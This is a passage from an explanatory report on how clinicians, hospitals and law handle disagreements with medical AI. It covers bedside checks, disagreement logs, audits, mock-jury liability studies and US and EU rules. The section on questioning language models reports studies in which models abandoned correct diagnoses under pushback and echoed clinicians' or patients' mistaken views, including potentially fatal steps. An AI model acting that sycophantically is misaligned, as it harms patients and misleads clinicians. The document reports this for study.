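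Before any correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues then gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, which changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on this correction. A check using a made-up intervention that should have had no effect found a difference of only 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

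## Checks before acting on a surprising recommendation

The lung radiologists who disagreed with their software looked at the scan again, while the breast radiologists usually glanced at the mark and moved on. Experiments and published advice suggest a more deliberate sequence of nine checks. An invented case shows the reason for each.

### One patient on a surgical ward

A 66-year-old man is in hospital four days after a surgeon removed part of his bowel and joined the ends. Dr Amari, the ward physician, thinks he is recovering well. Software that recalculates a risk score every hour has just given him 0.82 and a red label. Staff most fear a leak at the join, which can be fatal unless treated quickly.

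Before opening the alert, Amari writes down that the patient is recovering normally and puts the chance of a leak at 5%. She has to do this first because she can't form an unprompted opinion once she has read the details. In Xu's experiment, people given wrong advice did worse if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. A written estimate also stops her from believing later that she had been worried all along.

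She then checks what data the software received. The name and hospital number are his. The breathing rate of 28 is out of date, because a nurse measured it just after he had walked down the corridor, and it is now 18. The temperature was missing, so the software had used a normal value. A nurse measures it at 38.1°C. With both values corrected, the score is 0.74. One correction lowered the score and the other raised it, so if Amari had stopped after the first, she would have been editing the data until the score matched her own view. Wrong units can distort a score more than an old measurement can. A lactate of 18 milligrams per decilitre is about 2 millimoles per litre, which is close to normal, but a model that read the 18 as millimoles per litre would rate the patient as near death.

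Next, she checks whether he is the kind of patient the software is meant for. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises organisations to deploy AI tools in line with their intended use. The software's instructions cover adults on general wards from the second day after surgery, so he qualifies. However, the hospital's test of the software included only 30 bowel surgery patients, so the accuracy measured across all patients may not apply to him.

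Amari also needs to check what the score predicts, in this case death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, caution that a score of 0.82 is not necessarily an 82% probability. To read it as one, a clinician needs a defined outcome, a time horizon, a reference population and evidence that predicted risks match observed rates. At this hospital, 15% of patients with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 died or went to intensive care within a day. Amari's 5% was the chance of a leak, while the 15% covers any serious deterioration, so both could be right. Checking what each figure measures resolves some apparent disagreements. A surprisingly low score needs the same check because, as with the asthma rule, it may be low only because of the care that similar patients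 received.

She then looks for evidence that the model neither used nor produced. The man's abdomen is more tender than yesterday, and his C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, has risen when it should be falling. She now puts the chance of a leak at about 10%. The software's explanation lists breathing rate and age as the main reasons for the score. This adds no evidence because it only describes how the model used data she has already checked.

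A reference supplied by a language model isn't independent evidence until the physician has read it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time without a model's help and 82.6% with it. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But when their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. Differences between the questions may explain some of this, but the results suggest that a citation makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is correct.

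How much evidence the clinician needs depends on how urgent the decision is and whether it can be reversed. A CT scan exposes the patient to some radiation and contrast dye, while an unnecessary operation could seriously harm him. Waiting until the next day is also risky, because she could not undo the delay if he had a leak. A 10% chance of a leak justifies the scan but not the operation, which would require a much higher probability.

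Amari asks a surgeon to examine the man but doesn't mention the score, since a second opinion is most useful when it is independent. The surgeon suggests repeating the blood tests in the evening and scanning only if the results are worse. Amari then tells the surgeon the score, and they agree to scan now because a needless scan would do little harm.

Amari also tells the patient about the alert, because it affected the timing of his scan. Di Palma and colleagues consider AI's influence material when its output is a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritising an option, or for judging its urgency. Amari explains that software flagged him as possibly getting worse, that some of its data was wrong, and that his fever and tenderness are now her main reasons for wanting a scan. Di Palma and colleagues suggest asking the patient to explain the reason for the plan in his own words, which can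 reveal a misunderstanding.

The scan shows no leak, and he goes home three days later. Amari records her first opinion, both scores, the corrected values and her reason for ordering the scan. She also reports the missing temperature, because the same default could make another patient with a fever look safe. The normal result doesn't mean the scan was a mistake, because if the chance of a leak is 10%, nine out of ten such scans will find nothing.

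### When there are only minutes

Suppose instead that the man's blood pressure falls to 70/40 at three in the morning. The treatment software recommends norepinephrine and no more fluid, but the physician suspects internal bleeding, which would need blood and perhaps surgery.

The physician has no time to look up what the software predicts or which patients it is meant for. Staff should learn this before the shift, and the hospital could display it beside the output. Writing the report and explaining the AI's role to the patient can wait until the patient is stable. The physician still has to confirm that the reading is real by repeating the measurement and feeling the patient's pulse. The physician can state the suspected diagnosis aloud instead of writing it down.

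In *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026) propose three questions to ask before acting on a surprising recommendation. Does the current diagnosis still explain what is happening to the patient? Does any new evidence contradict it? Is there a dangerous alternative that the team must rule out now? They also recommend routinely asking the team "What are we missing?", because a nurse may have noticed something but not felt able to mention it.

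The physician can then choose steps that are useful under either explanation or easy to stop. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so the team can start a low dose while giving blood, watching the response and calling a surgeon. If the disagreement remains, the team can follow the emergency protocol it would have used without the software.

### Questioning a language model again

Asking a language model "Are you sure?" about surprising advice is quicker than ordering a test but adds no information about the patient. Di Palma and colleagues describe an evaluation of ten language models by Samsel and colleagues, *Too agreeable to be accurate?* (2026), in which diagnostic accuracy fell after this question. The models replaced correct diagnoses with wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones.

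The effect varies between models and tasks. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* put the question to four models after each of 376 exam questions. Together, the models changed 92 answers and ended up with four fewer correct. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 of its 40 answers, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. Four other models, including its successor o1, changed none. These are older models, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

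If a model gives the same diagnosis when asked again, that is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a model's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, and the model repeats 95% of its correct diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones. If it repeats this one, the chance rises only to 61%. A positive result from a separate test that is positive in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it would raise the chance to 93%.

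Arguing with the model can be worse than asking it again, because the model can include the physician's opinion in its answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. They first gave each model the case alone, then gave it the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. The model's diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's list 65.8% of the time when it worked from the case alone, and 93.5% of the time when it was also given the list. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

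When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of them may have just copied it. When the list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions, and largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points. The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that reviewers had classed as potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

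*ROUNDS* (2026) found that a wrong diagnosis lowered models' accuracy more when it appeared to come from a clinician than from a lay person. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, the accuracy of five models fell to 35.5% when a specialist had supposedly endorsed the wrong diagnosis. The models' stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so it didn't help identify errors. Patients can also mislead models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models after a patient had pushed a mistaken belief for three turns. On a set of hard cases, every model lost 0.9 to 6.5 points at three of the levels of belief tested.

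This complicates the first check. If Amari's software had been a language model that reads the notes, her written opinion could have steered its answer, and its agreement would have meant little. A hospital could avoid this by storing first impressions where the model can't read them. A physician who has already shared an opinion can at least say that it is uncertain. In Lopez's study, expressions of uncertainty restored the accuracy that three newer models had lost to misleading advice.

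Running the same question many times in separate sessions is more useful than pressing for a second answer in one conversation. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. The method removes unstable suggestions but not mistakes that the model makes every time. A physician can also ask the model which finding would distinguish the two diagnoses, then examine the patient for it. The finding is independent evidence even though the model suggested looking for it.

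### How well tested the bedside checks are

The sequence as a whole is a recommendation, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record one's own judgment first | Experiments on past cases found less harm from wrong advice |
| Check the inputs | Recommended; known data errors show why it matters |
| Check the intended use | Recommended; models often do worse on unfamiliar patients |
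| Establish what the output predicts | Recommended; several models greatly overstated risks |
| Look for independent evidence | Observed among lung radiologists, without a comparison group |
| Weigh urgency and reversibility | Follows from the arithmetic of benefit and harm |
| Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer | Calculations favour it if the colleague's errors are independent |
| Tell the patient | Recommended on ethical grounds |
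| Record the reason and report problems | In use at some hospitals; effect on patients unknown |

Di Palma and colleagues acknowledge that one author did all the coding for their framework and that nobody has yet tested it in practice. Réa-Neto and Vieira state that no controlled trial has shown that pausing to ask questions improves diagnosis. Running all nine checks for every alert would also leave clinicians less time for patients. It seems reasonable to reserve the full sequence for cases where the AI's advice would change what happens next.

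### Silent trials and local validation

Amari could interpret the score because her hospital knew what had happened to earlier patients with similar scores. A hospital can get this information from a silent trial, in which the model's scores are hidden from clinicians. The scores can't affect treatment, and the hospital can later compare them with patients' outcomes. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* places silent trials between external validation and studies of whether a model improves care, and notes that very few appendicitis models have reached that last stage.

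Tests on old records can miss practical problems. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that such tests don't show whether the variables a model needs are available at the point of care. For example, researchers might exclude patients with a missing temperature, but ward staff can't. A silent trial shows how often data are missing and how many alerts staff would receive each day.

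A dangerous model can pass a silent trial. The asthma rule would have passed, because patients with asthma would still have received intensive care. A silent trial also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the advice. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore proposes a separate evaluation with clinicians before routine use, and acceptance criteria set in advance for each stage.

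Hiding the output can also put patients at risk, as with the young adult in Kenya who died after red warnings that the clinician couldn't see. A hospital could ask someone outside the treating team to watch for the most urgent alerts, but intervening would affect the outcomes the trial was meant to measure.

Local validation should report results for important subgroups, but this takes many patients. Suppose 1% of the people screened have a disease, 10% have scars from lung surgery, and the disease is equally common in people with and without scars. The hospital must then screen about 50,000 people to find 50 who have both. If the model detects 45 of the 50, its sensitivity in this subgroup is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 98%. Few hospitals could screen that many people alone, but those using the same version of a product could combine their results.

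### A log of disagreements

After launch, the hospital can log cases in which the clinician and the AI disagree. Each entry should include the clinician's first judgment, the AI's output and version, the data it received, the action taken and the reason for it. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes an intensive care system that would let clinicians confirm, reject or qualify each output and would keep their replies for monitoring. Someone then has to adjudicate the logged cases, and any panel that does so shouldn't know which answer came from the AI.

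Suppose the hospital adjudicates 200 disagreements and the AI was right in 120 of them. Its share is p = 120/200, or 60%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

which gives 53% to 67%. The AI was therefore probably right more often than the clinicians in these disagreements. If 20 of the cases involved patients with surgical scars and the AI was right in 12, the share is again 60%, but the interval runs from roughly 38% to 82%. In this subgroup, the log can't establish whether the AI or the clinicians are more often right. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 92 cases, or more than four years if the hospital sees 20 a year.

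Cases that nobody can adjudicate add further uncertainty. If the hospital had another 100 disagreements with no clear answer, the AI could have been right in anywhere from 40% to 73% of all 300, before allowing for chance. The unresolved cases are probably not typical, because patients whose doctors dismissed the alert often have no further test. The hospital should therefore follow up some dismissed alerts, as the German researchers planned to do, and adjudicate a random sample of agreements to look for false confirmations. It should also count cases in which only the AI suspected disease separately from those in which only the clinician did, since the AI's odds of being right can differ greatly between the two groups.

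A log can also help after a software update. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool that clinicians at one health system use to search and summarise patient records. Scout gives each reusable task an identifier and logs every use, including the response, its citations and any feedback. Staff can rerun old tasks when the underlying model changes and identify who received a faulty output. Clinicians ran 752 tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two tasks had completed central review for use across the organisation. Follow-up lasted only 29 days after the system-wide release, too short to show whether people would maintain the process.

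### Audits, suspension and trials

One failure may mean that others are going unnoticed. Liu and colleagues describe how to investigate this in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). Auditors identify which parts of a system could cause errors and what the consequences might be. They then examine known errors, test subgroups and deliberately try to make the system fail. In the invented case, auditors would begin by counting how many other patients had a missing temperature. They could then delete the temperatures of patients with fevers to see how many alerts disappeared.

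The hospital also needs to decide in advance when it will switch the software off. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* recommends predefined triggers for recalibrating, suspending or retiring a model, a named clinical and technical owner, and a procedure for returning to the previous arrangement. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists signals to monitor, including accuracy in subgroups, missing values and how often clinicians override the AI. The override rate could rise because the model has got worse or because tired staff have begun to dismiss every alert, and only adjudicating the overrides can distinguish the two.

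A suspension rule based on very few cases will often be wrong. Suppose the AI is normally right in 60% of disagreements, and the hospital suspends it if it was right in fewer than half of the last 20. A model that hadn't changed would fail this test about 13% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the hospital used the last 100 disagreements. If the AI's rate really fell to 40%, the hospital would detect the drop about 97% of the time with 100 disagreements and 76% with 20. But at 200 disagreements a year, collecting 100 takes six months, so the hospital also needs a rule that suspends the software at once after a clear fault, such as data from the wrong patient.

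A log doesn't help much in evaluating a new treatment rule, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other treatment. A physician might reasonably accept an unusual dose for one patient after checking it, but a hospital needs a randomised trial before adopting a policy such as OVISS for everyone. If the policy reduced mortality from 41% to 36%, as its association with survival would imply, a trial would need about 3,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If physicians followed only half of the recommendations that differed from usual care, the effect might halve, and the trial would need about four times as many patients.

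Hospitals can rarely rely on developers to have done such trials. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

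### Hospital rules in practice

One hospital has published detailed rules for checking individual AI outputs. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-bed ward in Shenzhen that uses a language model for syndrome differentiation, the traditional Chinese method of classifying patients by patterns of symptoms. The software first compares the model's output with recorded symptoms and test results, and issues an alert if they are inconsistent. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then reviews the output and the original data, and can accept, change or reject the output. Physicians can override any recommendation. Nurses can reject suggested tasks but must consult a physician before overriding a diagnosis or treatment. The system logs every override.

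These rules make it clear who decides, but they differ from the bedside sequence in two ways. The physician sees the AI's answer along with the data, without first recording an independent judgment. Physicians must also give a reason for changing the output but apparently not for accepting it, so accepting is easier when the ward is busy. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove that difference. Peng and colleagues compared 108 patients before the change with 108 after it and report large reductions in nurses' walking and paperwork. They don't report how often physicians changed or rejected the AI's output, so their results can't show whether the two-step check catches errors.

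In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that focuses on the organisation, covering governance, transparency to patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It is broader than the Shenzhen rules about what the hospital does over time and how others can learn from its mistakes, but less specific about what a physician does with a single output. A hospital would need both, since a physician can reject a wrong output without anyone discovering that the software keeps making the same error.

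Practice seems weakest in continuing oversight. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, but the finding doesn't establish that. Some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention. Even if the 12 were a random sample with complete reports, as many as a quarter of all deployments could have had such a mechanism. Penda's clinics in Kenya, for instance, collected complaints from clinicians and adjusted the warnings in response.

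*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools never receive a systematic re-evaluation. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* presents a checklist for Britain's National Health Service and applies it retrospectively to two deployments. Recurrent problems included unclear routes for escalating disagreements between clinicians and AI, incomplete local validation and few rules for stopping the software. Preparations for procurement and data protection were more complete. The researchers didn't test whether different assessors would give the same ratings, and two deployments can't represent the whole service.

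*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes research on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied, so hospitals have limited evidence on how to improve their monitoring. They could compare methods by giving some wards a disagreement log with regular adjudication and others only an error-reporting form, then counting how many faults staff find with each method and how quickly they correct them.

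## Legal duties and liability when physician and AI disagree

A physician who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that decision in court. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same situation. Missing a tumour is not negligent in itself, because competent radiologists sometimes miss tumours. It is less clear how the law should treat a radiologist who misses a tumour that software had marked.

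People in the industry describe opposite legal dangers. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, quotes OpenAI executive Felipe Millon saying at a September summit, which OpenAI helped sponsor, that "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today." Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, worries about physicians who follow AI's advice. He argues that if the advice departs from the standard of care and the patient is harmed, the doctor who followed it has by definition violated that standard.

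Anderson's view is closer to the current standard of care, which depends on what competent physicians do, not on what a vendor thinks they should do. In a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of nearly 1,700 physicians said they used AI professionally, but that doesn't mean they consult it before every diagnosis. "By definition" is too strong, though, where competent physicians disagree, as they do about when to start vasopressin. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that reasonable practice may come to include it.

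### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might react in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They had 1,334 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the results.

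A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case again with 282 new participants. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it.

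| Brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no AI | 56% |
| First experiment: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| First experiment: AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| First experiment: AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| Second experiment: AI flagged it, radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
| Second experiment: AI flagged it, radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

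In the first experiment, the share who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points when the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag. It fell by only about six points when the AI also missed the bleed, and that drop could be due to chance. The lung cancer case showed the same pattern, with 78.7% finding the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the cancer and 63.5% when it had also missed it.

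The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. When a radiologist has rejected a flag, the more relevant figure is the share of the AI's flags that are false. Bernstein thinks jurors tend to assume that AI is always right, and says that people who know it makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. In the earlier screening example, the AI flagged about 958 people whom the physician cleared. Only 18 of them had the disease, so only those 18 could sue over a missed diagnosis. A jury in one of their cases would hear that the AI was right and the physician wrong, and might never learn that the physician was right about the other 940.

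The second experiment suggests that jurors also care about how the radiologist worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist did two, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but these figures make them 41% more likely. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the extra reading did not help the patient, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for taking care.

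The experiment can't establish which part of the procedure earned that credit, because the radiologist in the second version both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. If the early opinion made the difference, a written first impression might also protect physicians in other specialties, though nobody has tested that. Radiologists in the German screening programme who looked again after a safety-net alert and rejected it would have followed much the same sequence as the radiologist who read twice.

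### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Because the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, the AI's flag and the second reading very probably caused the differences in their answers. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often real patients would win. Participants read a short account and answered individually, whereas a real jury hears experts for both sides, receives instructions from a judge and discusses the case. Participants in the second experiment were also told that the missed bleed caused the brain damage, which real jurors may have to decide for themselves.

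Deciding as a group could make the differences larger. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like those in the second experiment, then before any discussion a majority would favour the patient about 94% of the time after a single reading and 47% of the time after two. Discussion or a requirement of unanimity could then shift the result either way.

According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, which is one reason the researchers used an invented case. Their results could still influence real payments, because lawyers and insurers consider what a jury might do when they decide whether to settle.

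### Unusual treatment advice

Anderson's warning concerns a physician who accepts unusual advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this situation by asking roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice.

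When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably if they had accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect physicians in the same way. Participants seemed to give credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI, and a physician could do only one of these when the AI recommended non-standard care.

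This goes against Anderson's prediction, at least for jurors' first reactions. But in a real trial, an expert witness would explain the standard of care, and a judge would tell the jury to apply it. In the experiment, harm followed whichever treatment the physician chose, so the results do not show how jurors would react to a physician who adopted an extreme dose that any colleague would have recognised as dangerous.

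### Pressure to order more tests

A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits could investigate everything the AI flags. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The extra tests would cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone would share the cost.

This pressure could lower the earlier threshold for action, which weighed the harm of needless action (H) against the benefit of needed action (B). If L is the extra weight that the physician gives to a missed disease because of a possible lawsuit, the physician will act when

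p > H / (H + B + L)

Suppose a biopsy helps an ill patient 30 times as much as it harms a healthy one. Without L, the threshold is 1/31, or 3.2%, so a physician should not order it for someone with the 1.9% risk in the screening example. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed disease seem twice as bad, L is also 30 and the threshold falls to 1.6%. The physician then orders biopsies for all 958 people, 940 of whom are healthy. The total harm to patients is about 1.7 times the total benefit. (These ratios are invented.)

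Legal pressure can sometimes help. In the same example, a repeat scan was already worth doing at 1.9%, and fear of a lawsuit might push a careless physician to order it. Taking another look at an existing image costs even less than a repeat scan.

Patients' reactions may push in the same direction. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, report a 2024 experiment in which 1,606 American adults imagined having a lung cancer screening scan. In one version, the AI measured a nodule at 9 millimetres, put the risk of cancer at 5–15% and recommended immediate further imaging. The radiologist measured it at 7 millimetres, put the risk at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months. A second version reversed the two opinions. In the others, the radiologist recommended waiting, either alone or with the AI's agreement.

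| What the participant read | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the radiologist's option |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63% |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 4.55 | 63% |
| Radiologist wanted more testing than AI | 4.63 | 64% |
| Radiologist wanted less testing than AI | 4.01 | 48% |

Participants also gave lower ratings to the radiologist who wanted less testing and were less willing to recommend that radiologist to friends. People who generally prefer as much medical care as possible approved of a radiologist who wanted more testing, while those who prefer as little as possible disapproved, and the two reactions largely cancelled out. But people who prefer little care did not give significantly more support to the radiologist who recommended waiting.

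Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients, like clinicians, may be prone to automation bias. The participants may also have been reasoning sensibly. They had no information about the accuracy of either the AI or the radiologist, and giving both estimates equal weight would put the risk at about 6%, within the range where the AI had recommended immediate imaging. The participants were also members of an online panel, not people at high risk of lung cancer, and they could not question the radiologist. Even so, both jurors and patients seem to judge physicians more harshly for doing less than the AI advised, which gives physicians reasons to do more.

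### When US rules require a reviewable basis

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules about whether a clinician can check a recommendation apply to the software and place no duty on the physician. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA's latest guidance keeps the resulting division between "device" and "non-device" software.

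FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out four conditions that software must meet to avoid being classed as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision or offer recommendations. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A product that fails any one of these conditions is a device and subject to FDA oversight, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products.

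Software must therefore allow independent review to be exempt from device regulation, but physicians have no general right to such review. The radiologist's lung software and EchoNext analyse images or signals, so they are devices no matter how well they explain their results. The FDA can clear such products even if users can't understand how they reach their answers.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption state the software's intended use, patient population, required inputs and, in plain language, how they built and validated the algorithm. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), advises that the more of a black box the software is to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device. The recommended disclosures would help a physician with some bedside checks, such as whether the patient belongs to the intended population,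 but a general description of the algorithm may still not explain why one patient received a high score.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but its guidance gives an example. The agency does not intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event within 24 hours. By that reasoning, the software in Dr Amari's case, which predicted death or transfer to intensive care within a day, would probably be a regulated device.

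The cardiovascular software also remains under FDA oversight if it uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. A product that relies on a pattern not yet described in medicine is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption. That seems sensible, since a physician can't check a recommendation against accepted sources if the pattern behind it doesn't appear in them.

The guidance is less helpful about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA says it won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. But a physician who disagrees with the recommendation may dispute that it is the only appropriate option. The guidance is also non-binding and does not address whether a physician who rejects a recommendation has been negligent.

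### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act deals with overriding more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale.

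These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

Article 14 does not shield physicians from liability if an override harms the patient. A hospital could also comply with the design rule and still discourage overrides.

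### Court rulings and proposals for new laws

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The decision concerned the developer's responsibility, so it doesn't establish whether a physician is negligent for rejecting correct AI advice.

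Lauren DeMoss, a healthcare attorney quoted in Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, says there is "not a lot of case law" on AI and malpractice. Neither DeMoss nor Bettelheim mentions a ruling on a physician who disagreed with AI. Such a ruling may exist but have drawn little attention, and private settlements would leave no precedent.

The AMA wants legislators to act before many such cases reach the courts. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes a framework the AMA released at the end of October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and opposes indemnification clauses, which can make a vendor's customers cover its losses when a patient sues.

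In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible if the product makes a harmful error. The call for new laws goes further than an earlier set of AMA principles, which asked for physicians' liability to be limited under existing legal approaches.

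Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in black-box systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid extra monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk. Developers can also use licences like the one in Alabama to protect themselves. If a law protected physicians and these licences still protected developers, an injured patient might have nobody to sue, so the AMA's proposals on physicians and vendors depend on each other.

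The AMA's position is also in tension with policies its delegates adopted in June, which treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. If physicians have the final say, it is harder to argue that they bear no responsibility for the result. The AMA's best answer is that physicians can't see some errors. For instance, software might base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't verify. That is a good argument for protecting a physician who had no reason to doubt the recommendation, but it is weaker when the recommendation conflicted with the physician's own judgment, because the conflict was a reason to check.

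The proposed protection would also do little for the radiologist in the mock trials, because the AI product didn't cause the patient's injury. The patient was harmed because the radiologist rejected correct advice. A law that protected physicians when they followed wrong advice, but not when they rejected correct advice, would give them another reason to defer to the software. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same test of reasonable care to both decisions.
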